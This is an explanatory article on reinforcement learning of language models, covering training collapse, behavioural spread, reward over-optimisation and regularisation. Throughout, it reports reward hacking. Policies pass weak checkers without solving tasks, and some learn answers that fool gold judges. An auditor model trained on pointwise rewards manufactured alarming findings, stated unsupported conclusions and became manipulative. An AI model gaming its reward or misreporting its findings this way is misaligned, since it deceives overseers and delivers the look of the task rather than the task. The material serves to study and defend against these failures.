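# Training instability in reinforcement learning of large language models: sudden behaviour change, reward over-optimisation and regularisation

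## How reinforcement learning changes a language model and how a run goes wrong

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a scorer grades the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make highly graded actions more likely. Developers of large language models apply RL late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a huge corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers. Much of chat assistants' manner comes from RL, as does much of "reasoning" models' skill at long mathematical and programming problems.

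Reinforcement learning (RL) is less stable than the earlier stages of training. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RL as more brittle than ordinary language-model training, but takes the many recent models trained this way as a sign that the problem is solvable. A run can break a model within a few hundred updates. It can also raise the model's score while the answers get worse, or change the model's behaviour on requests that were not part of the training. Regularisation refers to the methods trainers use to restrain the process, mostly by limiting how far the model can move from an earlier version of itself.

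### The training loop

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

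The trainer starts with a batch of prompts, and the policy generates one or more responses to each. Such a sample is a rollout; when the model works as an agent, a rollout can be a whole episode of searches, commands and results. A scorer then assigns every rollout a number, the reward. The training software subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of what the policy ordinarily earns on that prompt, and the remainder is the advantage. A response with reward 0.7 has a positive advantage if the policy averages 0.5 on the prompt and a negative one if it averages 0.9. Last comes the policy-gradient update, which changes the model's weights θ according to

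Δθ ∝ A(x, y) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

where x is the prompt, y the response, A the advantage and πθ(y | x) the probability that the policy gives to the response. The gradient term, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains, is the direction in the space of weights that makes the response more likely. The number in front of it sets the sign and size of the step. A response with positive advantage gains probability, one with negative advantage loses it, and an advantage of zero leaves the weights alone. Then the loop begins again, often for thousands of batches.

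The update can only strengthen or weaken responses that the policy itself has produced. The model never sees a correct answer, so it has little chance of learning a good response that the policy almost never samples. The score also usually applies to the response as a whole. In a classical RL problem such as balancing a pole on a cart, the agent receives a reward at every time step, but Lambert notes that in the standard language-model setup, one prompt and one completion make up the entire episode. A single score may therefore apply to several thousand tokens, including both sound and bad steps.

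### Where the reward comes from

In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response a person would prefer. The reward model then scores the rollouts. One of Lambert's examples is a request to explain opportunity cost, which has no answer key, but a good answer is clear, accurate and helpful. RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. If the task is to add up the primes below 20, the reward is 1 when the program extracts 77 from the response and 0 otherwise. For a coding task, the reward is 1 when the answer passes a set of unit tests.

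Lambert points out in *Lecture 10* that the rest of the loop is the same. In practice, though, an RLVR run may go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times.

In both cases training maximises a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true reward, which is what the trainers want. A reward model only approximates people's preferences. A program gives exact results, but only for what it tests. Lambert's sample unit tests for a Fibonacci function cover three inputs (0, 1 and 10), so a function that stored those three answers and computed nothing would pass all three tests. Earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task is called reward hacking.

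### PPO and GRPO

Many runs use one of two algorithms or a descendant of them. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples to get more out of the data. Schulman and colleagues reported that such reuse often leads to "destructively large policy updates" with the plain policy gradient. PPO therefore clips its objective so that pushing a probability beyond a set range doesn't improve the objective further. It also trains a value model, another network that predicts the remaining reward at each token, and uses these predictions as the baseline. Different tokens in one response can therefore receive different advantages.

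The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a language model for mathematics. GRPO keeps the clipping but drops the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy and takes up a similar amount of memory. It samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in the DeepSeek runs) and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For example, if one of four answers is right, the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all four answers earn the same reward, right or wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

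### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are. For a distribution P it is H(P) = −Σ P(i) ln P(i), measured in nats. If a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, a policy that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the maximum for two outcomes. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.325 nats, and a policy that always answers A has an entropy of zero.

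Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln(P(i)/Q(i)). It is zero when P and Q are the same. If the policy gives two outcomes probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and the starting model gives them (0.5, 0.5), the divergence of the policy from the starting model is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or 0.368 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, although practitioners often call it "KL distance". RLHF normally puts the policy first. Lambert notes in *Regularization* that this order makes the divergence large when the policy puts substantial probability on text that was unlikely under the starting model.

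A policy's entropy can stay the same while its KL divergence from the starting policy grows. If a policy choosing between A and B goes from a probability of 0.9 on A to 0.9 on B, its entropy is 0.325 nats before and after, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is 1.76 nats.

### One update by hand

Suppose the policy gives answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and A earns a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. The policy has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each answer. The softmax function converts the logits a and b into probabilities: P(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b). Both logits start at zero. The expected reward is p, the probability of A. Its slope is p(1 − p) = 0.25 with respect to A's logit and −0.25 with respect to B's. With a learning rate (step size) of 1, one update changes the logits to 0.25 and −0.25, which raises the probability of A to 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or about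 0.62.

That is the exact gradient, which averages over every answer the policy could produce. A real run has to estimate it from samples. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) gives the usual estimate for each logit as (reward − baseline) × (indicator − probability), where the indicator is 1 if the policy drew that logit's answer and 0 if not, and the probability is that answer's. With a baseline of 0.5, drawing A changes the logits by +0.25 and −0.25. Drawing B produces the same changes, because B's reward is below average and the update lowers B's logit. Without a baseline, drawing A would change the logits by +0.5 and −0.5, and drawing B would change nothing. The average is right in both cases, but without the baseline each draw's estimate is far off, and this kind of noise is one source of instability in longer runs.

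Further exact updates take A to 0.73 and then 0.80. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that such updates keep approaching the best policy, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate logit for every answer, and language-model training has neither. It also defines the best policy as the one with the highest reward, whatever that reward measures.

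### Three models that are easy to confuse

At most points, a run uses three versions of the model. The current policy is the version the optimiser is updating. The old policy is the version that generated the present batch of samples. The reference model is a frozen copy, usually from just before RL began. Their probabilities for answer A in the worked example are as follows.

| Moment | Current policy | Old policy | Reference model |
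|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first update | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After the first update | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After drawing new samples | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| After the second update | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the current policy is only 0.023 nats from the old policy but already 0.105 nats from the reference, the policy the run started from. A run made up entirely of small steps can still end far from its starting point. PPO's clipping compares the current policy with the old one, while the KL penalty penalises the policy for moving away from the reference.

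The three also change on different schedules. In *DeepSeekMath*'s algorithm, the current policy changes with every gradient step and the old policy with every new batch. The reference stays fixed for a round of training. The trainer may then replace it with the latest policy.

### Training data that move with the model

A model that learns by imitation trains on fixed examples, whereas in RL the examples come from the current policy and change with it. The second batch comes from a policy that already chooses A with probability 0.62, and the third from one that chooses it with probability 0.73. Much of RL's strength comes from this fresh sampling. DeepSeek's researchers compared training on correct answers from the starting model with training on correct answers sampled from the policy as it improved. The two did about equally well early on, when the policies were still similar, but fresh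 sampling was clearly ahead later.

The same property can make an error grow. Suppose the scorer is faulty and rewards B, the wrong answer. By the same arithmetic, the probability of B rises to 0.62, 0.73 and 0.80, and the policy produces the right answer less and less often. Once the probability of B reaches 0.99, about 96 per cent of GRPO groups of four contain only B. The advantages in those groups are all zero, so even if the scorer were repaired, there would be very little signal to correct the policy.

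Such loops can occur even when the scorer is correct. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a "death spiral" in models that learn to use a search engine. Right and wrong responses to the same query often resemble each other, so an update that lowers the probability of the wrong ones can also lower the probability of the right ones. As responses become less probable, the wrong ones get disproportionate weight in the gradient, and the probability of the right ones falls faster with each iteration.

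### Training collapse

Training collapse is a rapid loss of performance or coherence during a run. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a collapse in a 30-billion-parameter model during its fifth round of GRPO. Entropy had fallen sharply by step 4, and at step 20 one oversized update moved the policy far from its reference. From step 21 to step 70, the four responses to each prompt were nearly identical, so the advantages vanished, the gradient shrank from about 0.15 to 0.003, and the model learned nothing about its task.

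A model can collapse during training without losing the underlying ability. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) traces sudden drops in reward in a 1.5-billion-parameter model mainly to formatting errors. The model began to mix up the special markers that open a tool call or end a message, and fragments of them appeared in ordinary sentences. Imitation training on tool-use examples before RL made that model's reward curve smooth. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) describe something closer to a real loss of ability. In late-stage collapses under GRPO-style algorithms, their model became increasingly unable to use its different approaches to a problem, even when a prompt called for them.

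The point at which performance counts as broken is partly a convention. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), which concerns training for shorter reasoning, counts a run as collapsed when average reasoning length is below a threshold (500 tokens on the MATH-500 test) and accuracy is at least 5% below its peak for 200 consecutive steps. By that standard, every setting that penalised the length of wrong answers collapsed under prolonged training. One run without the penalty, from a different initialisation, also collapsed, which suggests that a single successful run is weak evidence that a training recipe is stable.

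### Over-optimisation

In over-optimisation, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stays flat or falls. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of runs on one or a few processors, Verma (2026) reports a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), such a decline can go unnoticed in RLHF because the loss goes down normally, the reward curve looks healthy, no error appears, and the human evaluation that would reveal it does not run alongside training.

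Over-optimisation in RLHF typically produces a model that agrees with users who are wrong, or one that earns more reward for a verbose answer than for a correct short one. Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, but they are not immune. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists correctly formatted answers with the wrong content, and invalid chains of reasoning in which each step looks plausible.

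Writers do not always distinguish over-optimisation from collapse. Lambert counts repeated text and unprompted switches of language as over-optimisation, but a model that produces them has also lost coherence. The distinction still matters because the causes can differ. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of models that learn from their own output, concludes that the dynamics of optimisation alone can make performance decline during such training, even with no misalignment in the reward model. Changing the algorithm may not prevent the decline. When *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) replaced a plain policy gradient with GRPO in a 7-billion-parameter model, the gap between peak and final performance in each training campaign stayed the same.

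### Behavioural spread

In behavioural spread, the model remains competent, but a behaviour it learned under rewarded conditions also appears where those conditions are absent. For example, a model rewarded for joking in one persona might start joking with users who never chose that persona. Released products have shown changes of this kind.

A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update for one prompt also changes the responses to others. The worked example cannot show this because it gives each answer its own logit. Trainers generally rely on this transfer between prompts. DeepSeek ran RL only on questions related to two English mathematics benchmarks, with written-out reasoning, and the model improved on every benchmark in the evaluation, including those in Chinese and those that required tools. Habits of tone or conduct can spread in the same way, and the reward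 cannot measure them on prompts that the run never samples.

### Why one remedy may not serve for another failure

Verma covers collapse and reward-driven failure in separate chapters. When reward rises while test results fall, Verma recommends first inspecting the reward's components and auditing behaviour, then making the reward depend on a correct answer. When entropy collapses and then explodes, Verma recommends first checking entropy, the spread of rewards and response length, then using a modified clipping rule.

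The worked example shows that smaller steps cannot fix a bad reward. With a faulty scorer and a learning rate of 0.1, the wrong answer still reaches 0.80, but in about thirty updates instead of the three needed with the larger step. Pulling a model back towards its reference also has limits. In the 30-billion-parameter collapse, the KL penalty kept pulling the policy back after the gradient from the task had vanished. The penalty term fell from 0.74 to 0.055 without any learning, so a trainer who watched only that number would have mistaken the fall for a recovery. The reward curve and the test score for the trained task may both be excellent even when behaviour has spread beyond that task, so detecting spread requires sampling the model on prompts unrelated to the training.

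## How far a reward can be optimised before quality falls

Over-optimisation usually follows a period of real improvement, because even a rough scorer is right more often than wrong. Researchers locate the point where quality starts to fall by grading the same answers with the scorer used in training and with either people or a stronger scorer not used in training.

### Why a good score stops predicting quality

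Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert distinguishes this effect from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised model also earns high scores on new prompts, but the score no longer tracks what users want. Testing on new prompts with the same scorer therefore cannot reveal the problem.

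Part of the trouble is that optimisation selects for the scorer's errors. Suppose a score is the true quality of a response plus an independent random error that averages zero, and both follow a bell curve. Responses with very high scores then tend to be good responses that also had a lucky error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the expected quality of a response with score s, which in this simple case is

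m + (s − m) · Vq / (Vq + Ve)

where m is the average quality, Vq the variance of quality and Ve the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. The score has become too optimistic, but quality still rises with it, so random error of this kind cannot explain a fall.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to the policy producing text unlike the reward model's training data. A reward model learns from comparisons between ordinary responses. If longer responses were usually better in those comparisons, the reward model may score longer responses higher in general. That rule works until the policy writes answers far longer than any in the comparison data. Each RL update starts from a policy that has already shifted, so these shifts can add up to a large change over a run.

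A scorer's average accuracy is a poor guide to how far its reward can be optimised before quality falls. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a paper on rubric-based rewards, argues that performance after training depends on how accurately the scorer rates the best responses. A scorer could rank 99 responses out of 100 correctly and still ruin a training run if it gives the top score to the hundredth, which is worthless.

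### Summaries that people liked less

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) made an early measurement with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They used RLHF with PPO to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and paid labellers to compare pairs of summaries. With moderate optimisation, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation.

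Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise against a reward model by training a series of policies on an earlier version of it. They varied the strength of the KL penalty, so some policies stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, labellers' approval fell increasingly far below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher predicted approval went with lower actual approval.

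These reward models were good by ordinary standards. One with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with labellers on 66.5% of comparisons between news summaries, close to the 66.9% agreement between labellers. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

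Stiennon and colleagues also selected summaries for high scores on ROUGE, an older automatic measure based on word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from imitation-trained models, but only about 50%, or chance level, on summaries from the model trained with human feedback.

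### A large scorer in the place of people

Human comparisons are too expensive for the hundreds of measurements that a precise curve needs, so Gao and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. The researchers held out 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy alone and recorded both the proxy and gold scores throughout.

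They optimised the proxy score in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the researcher keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The model's weights stay the same, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from the policy's unfiltered responses. The second was RL with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score R, measured relative to the initial policy:

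Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

RL: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the scorer. Roughly, a describes how fast quality rises at first, and b describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a gold score of a²/(4b). For RL the slope is a − b·ln d − b, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a gold score of b·d. The table uses illustrative constants, with a = 1 for both methods, b = 0.25 for best-of-n and b = 0.5 for RL.

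| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 (peak) | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 0.87 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 0.00 | 1.23 |

With these numbers, the gain from best-of-n is gone by a KL divergence of 16 nats, while the gain from RL lasts until about 55 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats. The RL formula has a known flaw near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

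Larger proxy scorers allowed more optimisation before quality fell. In the RL runs, *a* stayed almost constant as the scorer grew, while *b* shrank smoothly. In the example, lowering *b* from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to about 20 nats and raises the best gold score from 1.36 to 1.79. More comparison data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size did little better than chance.

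Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its peak gold score came at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The comparison covered only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models. The set-up also treats the gold scores as correct by definition, so it leaves out the error that arises because human labels can differ from what people want.

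### Why KL distances from different methods are not comparable

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the best-of-n peak in the table, at 4 nats, corresponds to about 147 samples per prompt. Once n is large, doubling it adds only about 0.7 nats. By contrast, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence in RL without a penalty grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

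The difference arises because best-of-n only chooses among responses from the initial policy, while each RL step builds on earlier changes to the policy. Some of these changes are unrelated to the reward. For example, switching from one synonym to another can increase the KL divergence from the initial policy without affecting either score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal at a low KL divergence.

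Lambert also notes in *Over Optimization* that PPO uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n. Ten nats is an extreme amount of selection for best-of-n but may be a modest distance for RL, so a trainer cannot assume that the KL divergence at which one method's gold score peaked is safe for another. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although RL reached a higher peak.

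### The KL penalty as a form of early stopping

Gao and colleagues also ran RL with KL penalties of different strengths. The penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but the gold score at that divergence did not measurably improve. They compared the effect to early stopping, because a penalised run settled at some KL divergence from the initial policy, and an unpenalised run stopped at the same divergence would have had the same gold score.

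On this evidence, the penalty can keep a run from passing the peak but cannot raise the peak. The researchers warned that the result might depend heavily on their training settings.

### How the amount of preference data sets the limit

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the expected gain in true reward can't exceed

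σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true reward among responses, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The idea resembles picking the best of several random draws. K limits how selective the policy can be, and M limits how many responses the scorer has any information about. Whichever limit is tighter determines the gain.

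The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so collecting ten times as many increases it by about 2.3 nats. Moving the policy beyond this budget gains nothing and risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In the main test, a curve in the square root of ln M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for a curve in ln M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The data therefore barely distinguish between the two logarithmic forms. The researchers used best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of sampled responses but did not train a policy, so it remains open whether PPO or GRPO runs follow the same law.

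### The same decline without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods do not use a separate reward model. A known formula links the reward to the best policy under a KL penalty, so these methods can replace the reward with the policy's own probabilities and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. One might hope this prevents over-optimisation, since there is no separate reward model to exploit.

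Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, also found over-optimisation in methods that do not train a separate reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts with three of these methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, at seven KL budgets each. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. For all three methods, the share of wins rose with the KL budget and then fell. Runs with wide budgets were often at their best after a quarter of the training data. The smallest model declined almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

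Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d did about equally well, so the results give little reason to prefer the logarithmic form. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to an under-constrained training problem. The preference pairs cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, and many different policies fit them equally well, including some that put probability on poor text outside the data. Within a given model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs predicted summary quality, so selecting models by these training statistics is risky.

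### When the scorer is a program

Checker programs change the form of over-optimisation but do not remove it. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and conclude that the outcome depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error.

Random reward errors mostly slow learning. If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate f and rejects right ones at rate g, a right answer earns on average 1 − f − g more than a wrong one. With f = 0.1 and g = 0.2, the learning signal keeps 70% of its strength. In one of the surveyed experiments, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% under correct rewards. But a different model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

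An error that depends on the response is far more dangerous, because the policy can reproduce it. In another experiment, a checker for arithmetic problems accepted any answer that contained a particular word. The policy's real accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when it was trained with a sound checker. The policy did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. The harm depended on how much reward the flaw brought and how often the policy triggered it by chance at the start.

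Natural checkers have such flaws too. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied logic puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of trains and has to find the rule that decides which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car". The checker tested only whether the answer gave each train the right direction, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule. A stricter checker renamed the trains before testing the answer, which makes such a list useless. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, changing only which checker gave the reward. The gap between the two checkers' rewards stayed near zero when the model was trained with the stricter one, but with the loose one it opened midway through training and kept widening.

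A small language model can be a worse checker than simple rules. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares the two on mathematics. The reward from a fine-tuned model diverged from GPT-4o's judgement after about 450 training iterations, and GPT-4o's scores for the policy later fell steeply. The reward from a rule-based checker stayed close to GPT-4o's judgement throughout. Rules often reject correct answers in unusual formats, but a policy cannot gain reward from these errors.

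A better test score does not prove that the reward was sound, either. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which random rewards raised one mathematics language model's test accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gain largely disappeared on a newer test and did not carry over to other model families. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the model may have seen the older test's problems before.

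### When the scorer is a model with a rubric

For tasks whose answers a program cannot check, trainers increasingly have a model judge responses against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured over-optimisation in this setting on medical and scientific questions. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the results with the same rubrics, and these grades were not used in training.

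Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65%. The judge would, for instance, accept half of a two-part requirement or credit a claim that the answer only hinted at. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, and HealthBench scores rose until the end of training.

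Training with the strong judge did not make the answers better overall. The panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. Even a perfect judge would have applied the same lopsided rubric, in which about 90% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% depended on correctness or on leaving something out.

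The way a rubric adds up its points can also cause problems, because a weighted sum lets easy criteria make up for missing a critical one (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, 2026). If a rubric has one critical criterion worth 3 points and four easy ones worth 1 point each, an answer that meets only the easy criteria earns 4 points out of 7, while an answer that meets only the critical one earns 3.

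Changing the reward can repair much of this damage. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) added a second objective that requires each part of a response to be necessary and correct. On one set of medical prompts, the model trained on rubric coverage alone beat the original model in 10.6% of comparisons. With the added objective, it won 68.0%, with similar coverage and shorter answers.

### When the stronger scorer fails as well

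The experiments above depend on a stronger scorer to reveal the decline. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale found a case in which the stronger scorer did not reveal it. They repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with language models as judges. GPT-OSS-120B was the gold judge and labelled data for smaller judges, which then supplied the reward. Judges that scored immediately produced the familiar pattern of rising training reward and falling gold score. Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring received very high gold scores.

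The researchers read the responses and found that these policies had learned a form of answer that deceived the gold judge too. It also deceived GPT-4.1, the judge of a public benchmark. On that benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several frontier models. The reasoning and non-reasoning judges had agreed with the gold judge to a fairly similar degree on fixed test data, so testing them before training would not have revealed the difference.

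Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a scorer actively, and warned that their scaling laws might break down with models that could. If the gold score never falls, someone has to read the answers to tell whether quality is still rising or the policy has found a weakness that both scorers share.

### Training an auditor at Anthropic

An experiment at Anthropic shows how much the form of the question to the judge can matter. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained the company's Claude Haiku 4.5 model to audit other models by questioning them to look for harmful or unintended behaviour.

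They first tried two pointwise rewards, which grade one investigation at a time. One scored how concerning the findings were. The other was a yes-or-no reward on target models whose instructions contained a planted hidden behaviour. The policy learned to game both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. The model trained on the concern score began pressing its targets for confessions, and the one trained on the yes-or-no reward became aggressive and manipulative.

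Rosu and Wang then switched to a pairwise reward, in which a judge compares two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. This reward held up better, perhaps because an unsupported claim is easier to spot next to another account of the same model. They also had to include targets with no hidden behaviour to keep the auditor from raising false alarms. In their best configuration, these targets made up half of each batch. The trained auditor then scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. It also came to favour controlled, systematic experiments over pressuring the target.

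Pairwise comparison does not always prevent over-optimisation. Liu and colleagues also trained policies with pairwise judges, and again an 8-billion-parameter model outscored some frontier models on the public benchmark, which is hard to explain by quality alone.

### Combining several scorers

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest or subtracting a penalty when the models disagree. A response that exploits an error in one model then gains little if the others do not share the error. Studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation, but the second study found that they do not eliminate reward hacking.

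The method fails when the scorers make the same mistakes, which is common because developers train them on similar data. Gupta and Joshi report that nine frontier judges in one study provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Statistical methods that correct for shared errors gave good results in one study and small gains in another, but neither study tested them in an RL run.

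### Refreshing and repairing the scorer

A trainer can also pause at intervals, collect new comparisons on the policy's current responses and train a new reward model on the kind of text the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that if a run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gold score rises by b·d·ln k. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.5, one refresh halfway to d = 2.72 (k = 2) would raise the final score from 1.36 to 2.30. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage and that distances add up. Refreshing the reward model also does not reduce the part of the loss that comes from random error.

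Repairing a judge after an attack has also partly worked. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers retrained a judge on the meaningless answers that had fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses that such answers had caused in earlier runs, but a new search still found answers that fooled the repaired judges about 9% to 31% of the time.

Another approach mixes in a trusted scorer during training. In the arithmetic experiments with planted flaws, using a correct checker on every tenth step was enough to make a lasting plateau temporary. Preventing a full collapse required a correct checker on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the word that triggered the flaw. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a correction based on audits of the checker's verdicts reversed the trend in a language model whose reward was rising while its correctness fell.

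If developers find a reward checker's flaws before training, they can fix them before the model learns to exploit them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests checkers with fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many generated inputs to see where it fails. Fuzzing can reveal, for example, that a code checker accepts printed output as proof that a function works.

### Held-out scorers and early stopping

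In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a simple held-out scorer. As Lambert describes it, they split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained the policy with RL against only one of these models but scored it with both. The two scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples, a sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model it was trained against. Two models of the same design can share flaws, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than disagreement. A panel of models from different companies, like that of Mahmoud and colleagues, reduces this overlap but costs more.

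Researchers can test such alarms by planting flaws. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build known biases into a judge to see when a policy starts to exploit them and whether a detection method catches this. Gupta and Joshi report experiments of this type in which policies exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps. Checking the policy only every few hundred steps could miss the start of exploitation.

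A trainer who tracks a held-out score can stop at its peak or go back to the best saved version of the model. The training reward does not show where that peak is. In all four main runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the training reward was highest at or just before the end, even when the panel's score had already begun to fall.

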